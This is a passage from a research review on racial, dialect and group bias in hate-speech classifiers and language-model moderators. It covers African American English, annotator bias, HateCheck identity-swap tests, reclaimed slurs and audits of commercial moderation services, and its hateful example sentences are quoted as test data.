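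Some of these accidental signals involve groups. In another dataset, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. In a third, built from Facebook pages on contentious topics, common Arabic names such as Nahid correlated strongly with abuse. Because of how researchers had chosen the pages, a classifier trained on them could flag a harmless post by someone with one of those names.

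Datasets also differ in their sources and definitions, so sampling may not explain the whole drop in performance between them. *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025) examined a narrower case by training three simple classifiers on tweets that earlier researchers had found with a single sentence pattern, a group's name followed by a negative verb. F1 was 71 to 74 on similar tweets but 51 to 59 on more varied ones. When a fifth of the varied tweets were added to the training data, F1 on the rest rose to between 65 and 71. The study left out large language models, whose training data might have included the test tweets, so its results don't show how those models would perform.

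### African American English in two Twitter datasets

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) is the most influential study of author groups. It examined two datasets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, who are people paid online for small tasks. The Davidson dataset has 24,783 tweets found with terms from a hate speech lexicon, and crowdworkers labelled 77% of them offensive and 6% hate speech. The Founta dataset has about 100,000 tweets labelled abusive, hateful, spam or none of these, with a larger share of likely abuse than a random sample would have.

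Neither dataset recorded the tweet writers' race, so Sap and colleagues estimated dialect from the words. They used a 2016 model built by matching about 60 million tweets with known locations to census figures on race. The model identified words associated with each population and used them to estimate the probability that a new tweet was in African American English (AAE) and the probability that it was in "white-aligned" English. Dialect is an imperfect proxy for race, since many Black Americans don't write in AAE and some people who do are not Black.

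In both the Davidson and Founta datasets, tweets that were more likely to be in African American English (AAE) were also more likely to have an abusive label. The correlation was 0.42 with Davidson's "offensive" label and 0.35 with Founta's "abusive" label. The correlations with the hate labels were much weaker, and slightly negative in the Davidson dataset.

Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on held-out tweets. The false positive rates below show how often the model assigned a label to tweets that crowdworkers had not given that label.

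| | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: false positive rate for "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson: false positive rate for "hate speech" | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Davidson: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Founta: false positive rate for "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta: false positive rate for "hateful" | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The Davidson model was much more likely to flag AAE tweets than white-aligned tweets, whether or not crowdworkers had labelled them offensive or hateful. It wrongly called AAE tweets offensive about five times as often. Among tweets that crowdworkers had labelled offensive or hateful, it gave the label "none" to 1.1% of those in AAE and 7.9% of those that were white-aligned. It was nevertheless more accurate on AAE.

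These rates come from unusual data, in which crowdworkers judged most tweets offensive. Sap and colleagues therefore also ran the models on two large collections not selected for abuse. On 56 million tweets sorted by estimated dialect, both models rated AAE tweets more than twice as likely to be offensive or abusive as white-aligned ones. The other collection came from 4,132 survey participants who reported their own race, so it didn't depend on the dialect estimate. On those tweets, the Davidson model rated tweets by African Americans about 1.5 times as likely to be offensive as tweets by white people.

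Neither collection had human labels for abuse, so to interpret the differences as bias, Sap and colleagues had to assume that tweets in each dialect are equally toxic on average. They acknowledged that checking this assumption would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

### Evidence from three more datasets

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) reached a similar result with a simpler classifier in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained it on five datasets, including the Davidson and Founta ones, and applied it to tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE or in white-aligned English.

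| Training dataset and label | Share of AAE tweets given the label | Share of white-aligned tweets given the label |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Davidson: hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Founta: abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Founta: hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Golbeck: harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem: sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

"Racism", in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, was the only label that a classifier gave significantly more often to white-aligned tweets. The classifier gave that label to at most 0.3% of either group's tweets.

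The two studies came from separate teams and used different types of model, which makes it less likely that the disparity came from one architecture. But they are not fully independent, because they share two training datasets and the same 2016 dialect model. Davidson and colleagues also had no human labels for the tweets they tested, so their table shows violations of statistical parity, not unequal false positive rates.

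Classifiers may label tweets in African American English (AAE) abusive more often than other tweets partly because of how the training data was collected. The Davidson dataset was built by searching Twitter for thousands of lexicon terms, and the terms common in AAE appeared more often than the others, so AAE was over-represented in the results. Annotators then added to the disparity. They were told to judge each tweet in context rather than by particular words, but many still labelled tweets offensive when they contained the form of the n-word ending in "-a", which many Black Americans use without hostility. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled the Waseem dataset, but the resulting classifier still called AAE tweets sexist almost twice as often. The subject of a tweet may also matter. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya,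 2020) found that some topics in the Founta dataset were both disproportionately associated with AAE and disproportionately labelled abusive.

### Does profanity explain the gap?

The AAE tweets in these collections contain more swearing, so the classifiers may be reacting to swear words rather than dialect. In the tweets that Davidson and colleagues tested, the "-a" form of the n-word was fifteen times as common in AAE as in white-aligned English, and "bitch" was more than three times as common.

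Both 2019 studies tried to address this. Sap and colleagues removed all tweets containing a given word, one word at a time, and recalculated the correlations. Almost all persisted. The exception was between AAE and "hateful" in the Founta dataset, where the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the n-word. But removing one word at a time can't rule out an effect of profanity as a whole. Davidson and colleagues instead compared AAE and white-aligned tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps between the two groups shrank, and some reversed. Among tweets with the n-word, the Davidson classifier labelled 58% of the AAE tweets hate speech, compared with 65% of the white-aligned ones. But among tweets with "bitch", the Founta classifier labelled 7.4% of the AAE tweets hateful, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned ones.

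The most direct test, in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), replaced the swear words in roughly 6,000 AAE tweets with milder ones, such as "butt" for "ass" and "man" for the n-word. The two models tested were based on BERT, a widely used neural network for language, and trained on the Davidson and Founta datasets.

| Model and label | Original tweets | Edited tweets | All 50,000 AAE tweets |
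|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% | 28.5% |
| Davidson: hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Founta: abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% | 19.9% |
| Founta: hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% | 5.4% |

Swear words caused many of the flags, especially for the "hateful" label. But the models still labelled more than half of the tweets edited to remove swear words as offensive or abusive. After "ass" was changed to "butt" in "Brittany dry ass", one model still labelled the tweet offensive and the other still labelled it abusive. Imperfect editing may explain some of the remaining flags. Harris and colleagues inspected 50 edited tweets and found that 78% had no swear words left and kept their meaning.

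Harris and colleagues also looked for an effect of grammar, sorting the tweets by whether they contained features such as the habitual "be" ("he be working out") or "ain't". The Davidson model labelled 25% to 29% of the tweets in each grammatical category as offensive, about the same as for AAE tweets overall. This is limited evidence that grammar has no effect, because the researchers didn't rewrite any tweet's grammar and compared AAE tweets only with other AAE tweets. A model that penalised the dialect as a whole could have produced the same result.

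The study also had no comparison group in Standard American English, so it can't show how much of the gap between dialects is due to profanity, though it found that profanity explains a large part of why these models flagged AAE.

Whether a classifier is wrong to remove harmless swearing depends on the rule it enforces. If the rule prohibits swearing, a model that removes "I saw his ass yesterday" is applying it correctly, and any complaint about unequal effects is a complaint about the rule. If the rule prohibits abuse, the same decision is a false positive, and such errors mostly affect the people who use the word most in harmless ways. The Davidson dataset's "offensive" category doesn't separate the two cases, because it includes profanity that attacks nobody.

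### Telling annotators about the author's dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators would label AAE differently if they knew what they were reading. They recruited different crowdworkers for each of three conditions and collected five judgements per condition on 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. A control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for AAE tweets:

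| | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Likely race shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to you | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made annotators significantly less likely to think that a tweet could offend anyone. Only the information about race significantly affected whether the tweet offended the annotators themselves.

Many of the labels changed when annotators received information that was missing from the original task, so the experiment shows that those labels were unstable, but not which labels were right. Besides identifying the dialect or race, the instructions included a statement that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, with the n-word as an example. Some of the change may therefore reflect compliance with the instructions, or a wish not to seem prejudiced, which Sap and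 colleagues mention as a possibility. About three quarters of the annotators were white.

The result is still useful to platforms. If a platform's rules allow reclaimed slurs, its annotators need to know that and have some evidence about the speaker. Otherwise they will apply the rule they would use for a stranger.

### Annotators' identities and attitudes

Annotators with the same instructions still disagree in patterned ways, so adding missing context to the instructions would not fully solve the problem. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then measured their beliefs with questionnaires. Five posts were racist towards Black people, five were harmless posts in AAE, and five contained swearing. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings for each.

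Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was strong, at −0.57, and statistically accounted for about a third of the variation in the ratings. Black annotators found the posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did, though both groups rated them highly offensive.

The results for AAE were much weaker. In the first study, annotators' racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.09 with rating the AAE posts as racist, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and no significant association with rating them offensive. In the second, conservative annotators found AAE posts somewhat more offensive, but the association with racist beliefs just missed statistical significance. The data give much stronger support to the claim that prejudiced annotators excuse racism than to the claim that they condemn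 AAE, though later summaries often give the two claims equal weight.

The annotators' race made no significant difference to how offensive they found AAE posts. The first study had only about 80 Black participants and five AAE posts, so it could have missed a modest difference. Even so, it gives little reason to think that hiring more Black annotators would by itself stop the over-labelling of AAE.

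Other studies also find that annotators' backgrounds matter, but they differ on which characteristics matter most. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that Black participants rated the same comments as significantly more offensive than other racial groups did, and that people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people. It found no significant difference between men and women. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which analysed several datasets, found that both ethnicity and gender consistently contributed to polarised labels. *Who and What?* (2026) found that only two annotator characteristics predicted toxicity ratings in all three of its splits of the data. These were how comfortable the annotator was with seeing the particular post and how strongly the annotator wanted it removed. Neither is demographic, and both are close to being toxicity judgements themselves,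 so they may predict the rating without explaining it.

The results probably differ partly because the posts differ. Annotators' race had some association with their ratings of anti-Black posts, but Sap and colleagues detected none with ratings of posts in AAE. Group averages also hide disagreement within groups. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, argues that sorting annotators into members and non-members of the targeted group is not enough, because members disagree about which uses are acceptable.

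*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that more than half did not report any annotator demographics. Most merged several annotations into a single label, and 48 did so by simple majority. If five people label a post and only the two who belong to the group it attacks call it abusive, a majority vote labels it harmless. Later users of the dataset can't tell that the annotators disagreed, or who was on each side.

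### How biased labels distort a measured disparity

Annotators' mistakes affect testing as well as training, because developers usually get both sets of labels from the same people. Suppose a group writes 1,000 posts, of which 100 are abusive and 900 harmless, and annotators wrongly label 180 of the harmless posts abusive. An evaluator compares two classifiers. The first has learned the annotators' mistakes and flags all 280 posts that they labelled abusive, plus 45 others. The second flags exactly the 100 abusive posts.

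| | Actual rate | Rate measured against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier, false positive rate | 225/900 = 25% | 45/720 = 6% |
| First classifier, false negative rate | 0/100 = 0% | 0/280 = 0% |
| Second classifier, false positive rate | 0/900 = 0% | 0/720 = 0% |
| Second classifier, false negative rate | 0/100 = 0% | 180/280 = 64% |

An evaluator using these labels would miss four fifths of the first classifier's wrongful flags. If this classifier's false positive rate for everyone else were 5%, the evaluator would conclude that it treated the groups almost equally. Using the same labels, the second classifier appears to miss most of the group's abuse. This test could lead a developer who had completely fixed the bias to undo the fix.

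Labeling errors can also make over-moderation look worse than it is. Suppose the annotators instead overlook 40 of the 100 abusive posts, perhaps because they don't know the slang. A classifier that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 45 harmless posts has an actual false positive rate of 5%. The rate measured against the labels is 9%, because the 40 overlooked posts also count as wrongful flags.

In 2019, Sap and colleagues scored their models against the original crowdworkers' labels. If those crowdworkers had mislabelled many harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the models probably flagged most of those tweets too, and those flags counted as correct. The actual false positive rate for AAE would then be higher than 46.3%. If the crowdworkers had instead overlooked abuse in AAE, the actual rate could be lower. Determining it would require new labels from people who know the dialect.

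Biased labels also weaken the argument that unequal error rates are justified when groups differ in how often they post abuse. Evaluators use the labels to estimate how often each group does so. If annotators label too many of one group's posts as abusive, that group will seem to post more abuse than it does, and the inflated estimate will appear to justify the classifier's extra flags.

### What studies from 2025 and 2026 add

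Much current writing relies on the older evidence. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), for instance, bases its claim that moderation penalises dialect on studies from 2018 to 2022, which can't establish how current systems behave.

Some old models remain in use. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested a publicly available BERT model trained on Wikipedia comments, using 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for Standard American English. The average score for "identity hate" was 8.8 times as high for AAE, but both averages were below 0.05, so few of these tweets would have crossed an ordinary threshold for that label. Ghimire assumed that every tweet was harmless and took the tweets from the same 2016 collection as the earlier studies. The results confirm that an older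 model still has the disparity, as expected, since nobody had retrained it.

Evidence on newer systems is more mixed. *Not Safe for All* (2026) translated prompts for image generators into several dialects. One text filter's false positive rate rose from 15.6% for standard English to 32.4% for AAE, but fell for Jamaican English. Another filter caught slightly fewer toxic prompts in AAE. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem in reward models, which score replies during chatbot training. The reward models' agreement with human preferences was 4% lower on average for texts in AAE. Reward models don't moderate posts, but a bias in them could carry over into the chatbots they help train.

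*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audited general-purpose language models and models built for moderation, and found that their agreement with human judgement on reclaimed slurs was close to chance and often below it. The models built for moderation were not consistently better than the general-purpose ones.

Language models have also begun to replace human annotators. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models label pairs of texts with the same content in AAE and standard English, and reported that the labels followed racial stereotypes. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 examples in Bangla and found widespread bias and strong sensitivity to small changes in the instructions. Larger models were not consistently more reliable. A classifier trained on such labels can inherit the language model's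 bias, just as older classifiers inherited the bias of crowdworkers. If developers use the same model to label the test data, the test may hide that bias.

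## Controlled tests that change only the group or the dialect

Tweets in African American English differ from other tweets in topic and vocabulary as well as grammar, so it is hard to tell from collected tweets which of these differences affects a classifier's decisions. Controlled tests address this by changing one thing and keeping everything else the same. An identity-swap test changes only the group named in a sentence and compares the classifier's decisions. If a classifier flags "I hate immigrants" but not "I hate women", the difference must come from the word that changed. Similar tests keep the message and change the dialect, or keep the text and change the information about the author given to the classifier.

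### How HateCheck is built

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method from software engineering called functional testing, which checks each thing a program should be able to do with its own set of inputs. They listed 59 candidate functions from earlier research and from interviews with 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. They kept 29 for which they could write sentences with an undisputed label. They left out humour because whether a joke is hateful is often a value judgement.

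Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, such as threats, dehumanising statements and hate with altered spelling. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hate. For example, "No [group] deserves to die" tests whether a model handles negation, and "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting" tests whether it handles counter-speech.

Most of the sentences come from templates with a slot for a group's name. Röttger and colleagues filled the slot with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators then labelled each of the 3,901 sentences. For 22 sentences, fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. Röttger and colleagues removed those sentences and every other sentence made from the same templates, 173 in total, so that no group would have fewer hateful sentences than the others.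 The final suite has 3,728 sentences, of which 69% are hateful.

### What the first tests found

In December 2020 and January 2021, Röttger and colleagues ran the suite on two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. They also tested two BERT models they had trained on the Davidson and Founta datasets. The table shows the percentage of sentences each system classified correctly.

| | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
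|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful sentences | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless sentences | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Neutral statements about a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |

Perspective caught nearly 90% of the hateful sentences but wrongly flagged about 84% of the counter-speech that quoted hate. SiftNinja did well on most harmless sentences only because it flagged so few sentences overall.

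The accuracy of the two BERT models also varied by group. The one trained on the Davidson dataset classified 35% of the template sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for every other group. The one trained on the Founta dataset was least accurate on sentences about disabled people, at 37%. The models shared an architecture, so their training data probably caused the difference between them. Perspective's accuracy was about 80% for all seven groups. SiftNinja's was also fairly even but much lower, at 23% to 28%, so a classifier can have similar accuracy across groups and still perform poorly for all of them.

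Researchers have since extended the method to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) adds Southeast Asian languages and tests recent language models on them. In one set of its results, Gemini recognised 93% of implicitly derogatory statements and DeepSeek 29%.

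### An identity-swap test of four language models

Some of HateCheck's sentences exist only for some groups, so its raw results aren't strictly comparable across groups. Wang and Song therefore used the 421 templates that appear in identical form for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless. In September 2026 they ran four language models on the resulting 2,947 sentences and the rest of the suite.

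Their main measure is the within-template excess error. For one template, let e be 1 if the model misclassifies the sentence about a given group and 0 if it gets it right. Then:

Excess error for group g = average over templates of (e for g − mean e for the other six groups)

If a model misses a hateful sentence only when it is about women, that template adds 1 to the sum for women. If it also misses the sentence for three of the other six groups, the template adds 0.5. If it misses all seven versions, the template adds nothing. The measure therefore shows only how the model treats each group relative to the others, and the seven groups' scores always sum to zero. Wang and Song calculated it separately for hateful templates, to get an excess false negative rate, and for harmless ones, to get an excess false positive rate.

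| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates where the decision depended on the group | Excess false negative rate for women, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

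The model with the lowest balanced accuracy had the smallest gap, and the most accurate model had the second largest. Hy4 Preview missed 32 hateful sentences about women, or about 10% of the 325 templates, compared with an average of about 1.5% for the other six groups. The extra misses lowered its balanced accuracy by only about half a percentage point because the suite contains 2,563 hateful sentences.

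The misses included easy sentences as well as difficult ones. Eight were explicit expressions of strong dislike, four contained profanity and nine had altered spelling. Hy4 Preview also missed hateful sentences about immigrants 2.9 points more often than the same sentences about other groups.

### The models' stated reasons

Wang and Song prompted each model to give a brief reason with its decision. They then compared the reasons for the missed sentences about women with those for the same sentences about other groups. For "I really can't stand women like you", Hy4 Preview described "personal dislike toward a specific individual". For the same sentence about trans people, it described an aversion to transgender people as a group and classified the sentence as hate speech.

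A keyword search found that, for 22 of the 30 sentences Hy4 Preview missed, its reason either described the hostility as personal or denied that it was aimed at a protected group. The same was true for 9 of the 16 sentences DeepSeek Flash missed and 4 of the 6 that GLM-5.3-Flash missed. When the models correctly flagged the same sentence about another group, at most 7% of their reasons did this.

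A language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its decision, so Wang and Song treat the explanations as the criteria that the model presents to its users. The explanations are enough to show an inconsistency, since a moderator reading both would see different rules applied to the same sentence, but they don't establish what caused the different decisions.

Swapping the group may also change a sentence's meaning. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to an individual, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the person's group, so it is somewhat more reasonable to read a threat to murder "that woman" as personal. However, HateCheck's annotators agreed that the versions it kept were hateful, and this reading can't explain why Hy4 Preview missed "Women are just so sickening". Similarly, Hy4 Preview treated the claim that allowing more immigrants into government will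 ruin the country as political commentary. The same claim about Black people is harder to read as an opinion on policy.

### Why a definition did not close the gap

The gap for women might have arisen because the original prompt named the category "hate speech" without defining it or saying whether abuse of women counted. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which covers abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it, and lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4 Preview's gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek Flash's from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither fall was statistically significant, but the intervals are wide enough to include a useful improvement. GLM-5.3-Flash's gap barely changed.

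The models' stated reasons suggest that the definition helped so little because it leaves the reader to judge whether a woman is attacked as an individual or for being a woman. The models treated the sentence as an attack on one woman, though they generally didn't deny that women are a protected group. Even with the definition in the prompt, DeepSeek Flash described a threat to murder "that woman" as violence towards an individual, not an attack on her for being a woman.

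The definition also raised Hy4 Preview's excess false negative rate for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It lists national origin but not immigration status. The model missed 13 sentences that it had previously caught, and the stated reason was that the definition did not include immigrants. Anyone who rewrites a moderation prompt to fix one group's results therefore needs to retest the others.

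*Policy Over Purpose* found similarly mixed effects when it added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to prompts about 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. The definitions improved the decisions of GPT-4o and three other systems but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' explanations changed more consistently, repeating words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie", whichever label the model chose. Google's ShieldGemma gives a probability that a post breaks a written policy, and adding a line that allowed reclaimed language lowered this probability by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses. The line also lowered it by 0.06 for derogatory uses, which makes real abuse easier to miss.

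### Do matched sentences remove the bias or locate it?

Wang and Song's results for harmless sentences were very different. Across the whole suite, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors about Black people were among HateCheck's 19 sentences with a reclaimed form of the n-word, so it wrongly flagged about two fifths of those sentences.

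The 96 harmless templates shared by all seven groups contain no reclaimed slurs. On these, GLM-5.3-Flash's excess false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Most of the other apparent gaps also shrank towards zero. Reclaimed slurs can't explain the remaining 3.6 points, but that figure comes from at most five wrongly flagged sentences. Each additional error moves a group's rate by about one point, so the test is too small to rule out gaps of one or two points, which would matter on a platform where the usual false positive rate is 1%.

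Matched sentences test only whether changing the group's name changes the decision, so a classifier can pass and still remove harmless posts that contain reclaimed slurs. In an invented example, a classifier wrongly flags 40% of harmless posts that contain a reclaimed slur and 1% of all other harmless posts, whoever writes them. If 5% of group A's harmless posts contain such a word, and 0.1% of group B's do, the false positive rate is about 3% for A and 1% for B, yet a matched-sentence test could find no disparity.

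The matched comparison therefore shows that the bias lies in how the model treats certain words, which affects how to fix it. Adding harmless sentences that name Black people to the training data would do little for a model that already handles the name well. The model needs examples of those words being used in a reclaimed way, or evidence about who is speaking.

Counter-speech raises a similar problem. MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it, a much better result than Perspective's in 2020. The errors were spread evenly across the groups, so they add almost nothing to any group's excess error. On a real platform, such errors would still affect more posts from groups that receive, and so quote, more abuse.

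### Reclaimed slurs when the author is known

HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs but gives no information about who wrote them. Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful speech detection by language models exhibits gender-queer dialect bias*, built a dataset called QueerReclaimLex to test what happens when a model has that information. They took 109 tweets with apparently harmless uses of LGBTQ+ slurs, all by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and turned them into templates. They filled each template with eight terms in turn, including "queer", "dyke" and "sissy".

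Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged the posts, two per post. They marked whether each post would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur names, and whether it would be harmful if the author did not. They considered 15.5% of posts harmful if the author was in the group and 82.4% if the author was not. This difference is partly due to Dorn and colleagues' definition of harm, because most of its criteria, including using a slur pejoratively, applied only to authors outside the group.

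Dorn and colleagues tested two toxicity classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify, and three language models that are now old. The language models received the post alone, the post with a statement of whether its author belonged to the group, or the post with that statement and four worked examples. The table gives results for posts by group members. Dorn and colleagues reported precision and recall. The approximate false positive rates follow from these by Chouldechova's equation, assuming that 15.5% of the posts were harmful.

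| | Post alone: precision, recall | Implied false positive rate | Author stated, with examples: precision, recall | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.18, 0.97 | 81% | 0.31, 0.90 | 37% |
| Llama 2 | 0.19, 0.90 | 70% | 0.40, 0.78 | 21% |
| Mistral | 0.24, 0.65 | 38% | 0.32, 0.28 | 11% |

GPT-3.5 flagged about four fifths of the harmless posts when it was given only the post. Telling the models who the author was and adding examples more than halved the rate of wrongly flagged posts for all three, although Mistral then missed most of the harmful posts. A platform would still struggle to use a classifier that wrongly flags a fifth or more of such posts, and the platform would need to know each author's identity.

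Dorn and colleagues report even worse performance on 464 posts whose wording, such as "some of us", made it clear that the author belonged to the group. F1 never exceeded 0.24 out of 1, and they conclude that the models did not use these clues. However, F1 also falls when harmful posts are rare, and the reported recall figures fit a subset with only 15 harmful posts. If so, GPT-3.5, given the post alone, wrongly flagged about 59% of the harmless posts in this subset, compared with 81% overall. The rates for Llama 2 and Mistral were also lower in this subset than overall. The models may have made some use of the clues, or the posts may have been milder.

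The study also overstates how often classifiers make such errors in practice, because Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic. It gives better evidence about what the models relied on. The choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements, but at least 19% of the variation in the language models' scores when the prompt contained only the post. That share fell as the prompt included more context.

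Annotators can disagree about a post even when they know whether its author belongs to the relevant group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators whether they would want a moderation model to report a post if its author were a member of the relevant group, and whether they would if the author were not. Agreement was low even when they assumed the author was a member, at 0.17 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Dorn and colleagues' annotators gave the same answer for 83% of posts by members, perhaps because they had a detailed definition.

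*IYKYK* also compared Perspective's scores with the share of annotators who wanted each post reported. For posts containing the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not. In effect, Perspective scored these posts as if their authors were not Black.

### Adding a speaker's identity or dialect

Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, tested whether information about the speaker changes a decision about hate speech. They changed 3,000 sentences in two ways for each of five linguistic identities, by adding a phrase that stated the speaker's identity and, separately, by rewriting the sentence with features of the matching dialect. They ran the original and changed versions through three large language models and one smaller model, and counted how often the decision flipped.

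Dialect features changed more decisions than explicit statements of identity did. The share of decisions that changed also varied between identities, and larger models were more stable. A platform can't remove the sensitivity to dialect by hiding authors' names and profiles, since the dialect is in the post itself.

A flip rate combines flips in both directions and doesn't show which version the model labelled correctly. A model that wrongly flagged the original and correctly cleared the dialect version would count as unstable, although the change helped the speaker. To measure over-moderation, an evaluator would need to count flips from harmless to hateful separately, using only sentences that people judge harmless in both versions.

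The dialect rewrites are also less controlled than a one-word swap, because Malik and colleagues generated them with a language model, Llama 3 8B. The model may have exaggerated the dialect, softened an insult or changed the meaning, and any of these could change the classifier's decision. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2025) combined automatic rewriting with human-assisted translation to cover 60 language varieties. Fluent speakers would still need to confirm that each version means the same thing.

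### From test sentences to real posts

A well-matched swap shows that a single change altered one model's decision on one sentence, but how far the result applies to other text is less certain. HateCheck's sentences average about nine words and usually make one clear statement, while real posts contain jokes, links and references to earlier conversations. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) tests how much a template's wording matters by making small edits, such as adding an exclamation mark or changing "is" to "was". If edits like these change the measured bias, a result from one wording may not hold for another.

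Researchers can instead swap the groups named in real posts. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial services, found that the effect of a swap varied more in real sentences than in templates, because the rest of the sentence interacted with the group's name. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used language models to make the swaps. One method let the model choose the replacement group and produced 15,175 new posts, while another gave it a list of groups and produced 21,562. Groups are harder to swap cleanly in real posts than in templates. A post about wearing a hijab to work stops making sense if "Muslim" becomes "gay", and a classifier's score may change because of the nonsense.

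HateCheck's sentences and labels have been public since it was published, so newer language models may have seen them in training. This contamination could inflate their overall accuracy. It is a less convincing explanation for the gap affecting women, since a model that had memorised the suite should get all seven versions right. But memorisation could hide other gaps, so finding no disparity on a public suite is weaker evidence than finding none on new sentences. Röttger and colleagues also point out that good scores show that a model lacks a particular weakness, not that it works well in general.

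Even a fresh and natural set of sentences would not give a platform's error rates. More than two thirds of HateCheck's sentences are hateful, and each group appears equally often in the shared templates. On a platform, abuse is rare, and some kinds of sentence are thousands of times more common than others. An 8.3-point gap on 325 templates doesn't mean a platform using Hy4 Preview would miss 8.3 percentage points more of the abuse aimed at women, because real abuse of women may use different words. *HateDay* (2024) therefore evaluates models on a representative sample of one day's Twitter posts, alongside HateCheck and older research datasets.

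After launch, an operator can rerun the fixed sentences whenever the model or the prompt changes. Because the sentences stay the same, any new error must come from that change. Rerunning them can't reveal errors on slang that is newer than the sentences.

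## Outside audits of commercial moderation services and chatbot safety filters

Many websites send comments to a moderation service run by a company such as Amazon, Google or OpenAI instead of building their own abuse classifiers. The service returns scores for different kinds of abuse. In a black-box audit, researchers send text to the same services and study the scores without access to the model or its training data. These audits can show whether commercial products share the faults of research models, but not how often those faults affect real users.

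### How a black-box audit works

The auditor starts with texts that people have labelled abusive or harmless, ideally with a record of which group each text mentions. The labels follow the dataset's definition of abuse, which may differ from the service's. Services also return separate scores for categories such as insults and threats, so the auditor has to decide which scores correspond to the dataset's label. *Lost in Moderation*, which audits five services, selects the relevant categories and uses the highest score among them.

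The auditor then chooses a threshold, counts the errors and compares the groups. The comparison is reliable only if the labels are right and each group's texts are equally difficult to classify. Because one group's texts may be harder, the auditor can add an identity-swap test, which changes only the group named in a text and checks whether the score changes. Masking other words shows what else the score depends on.

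### Five services, four datasets

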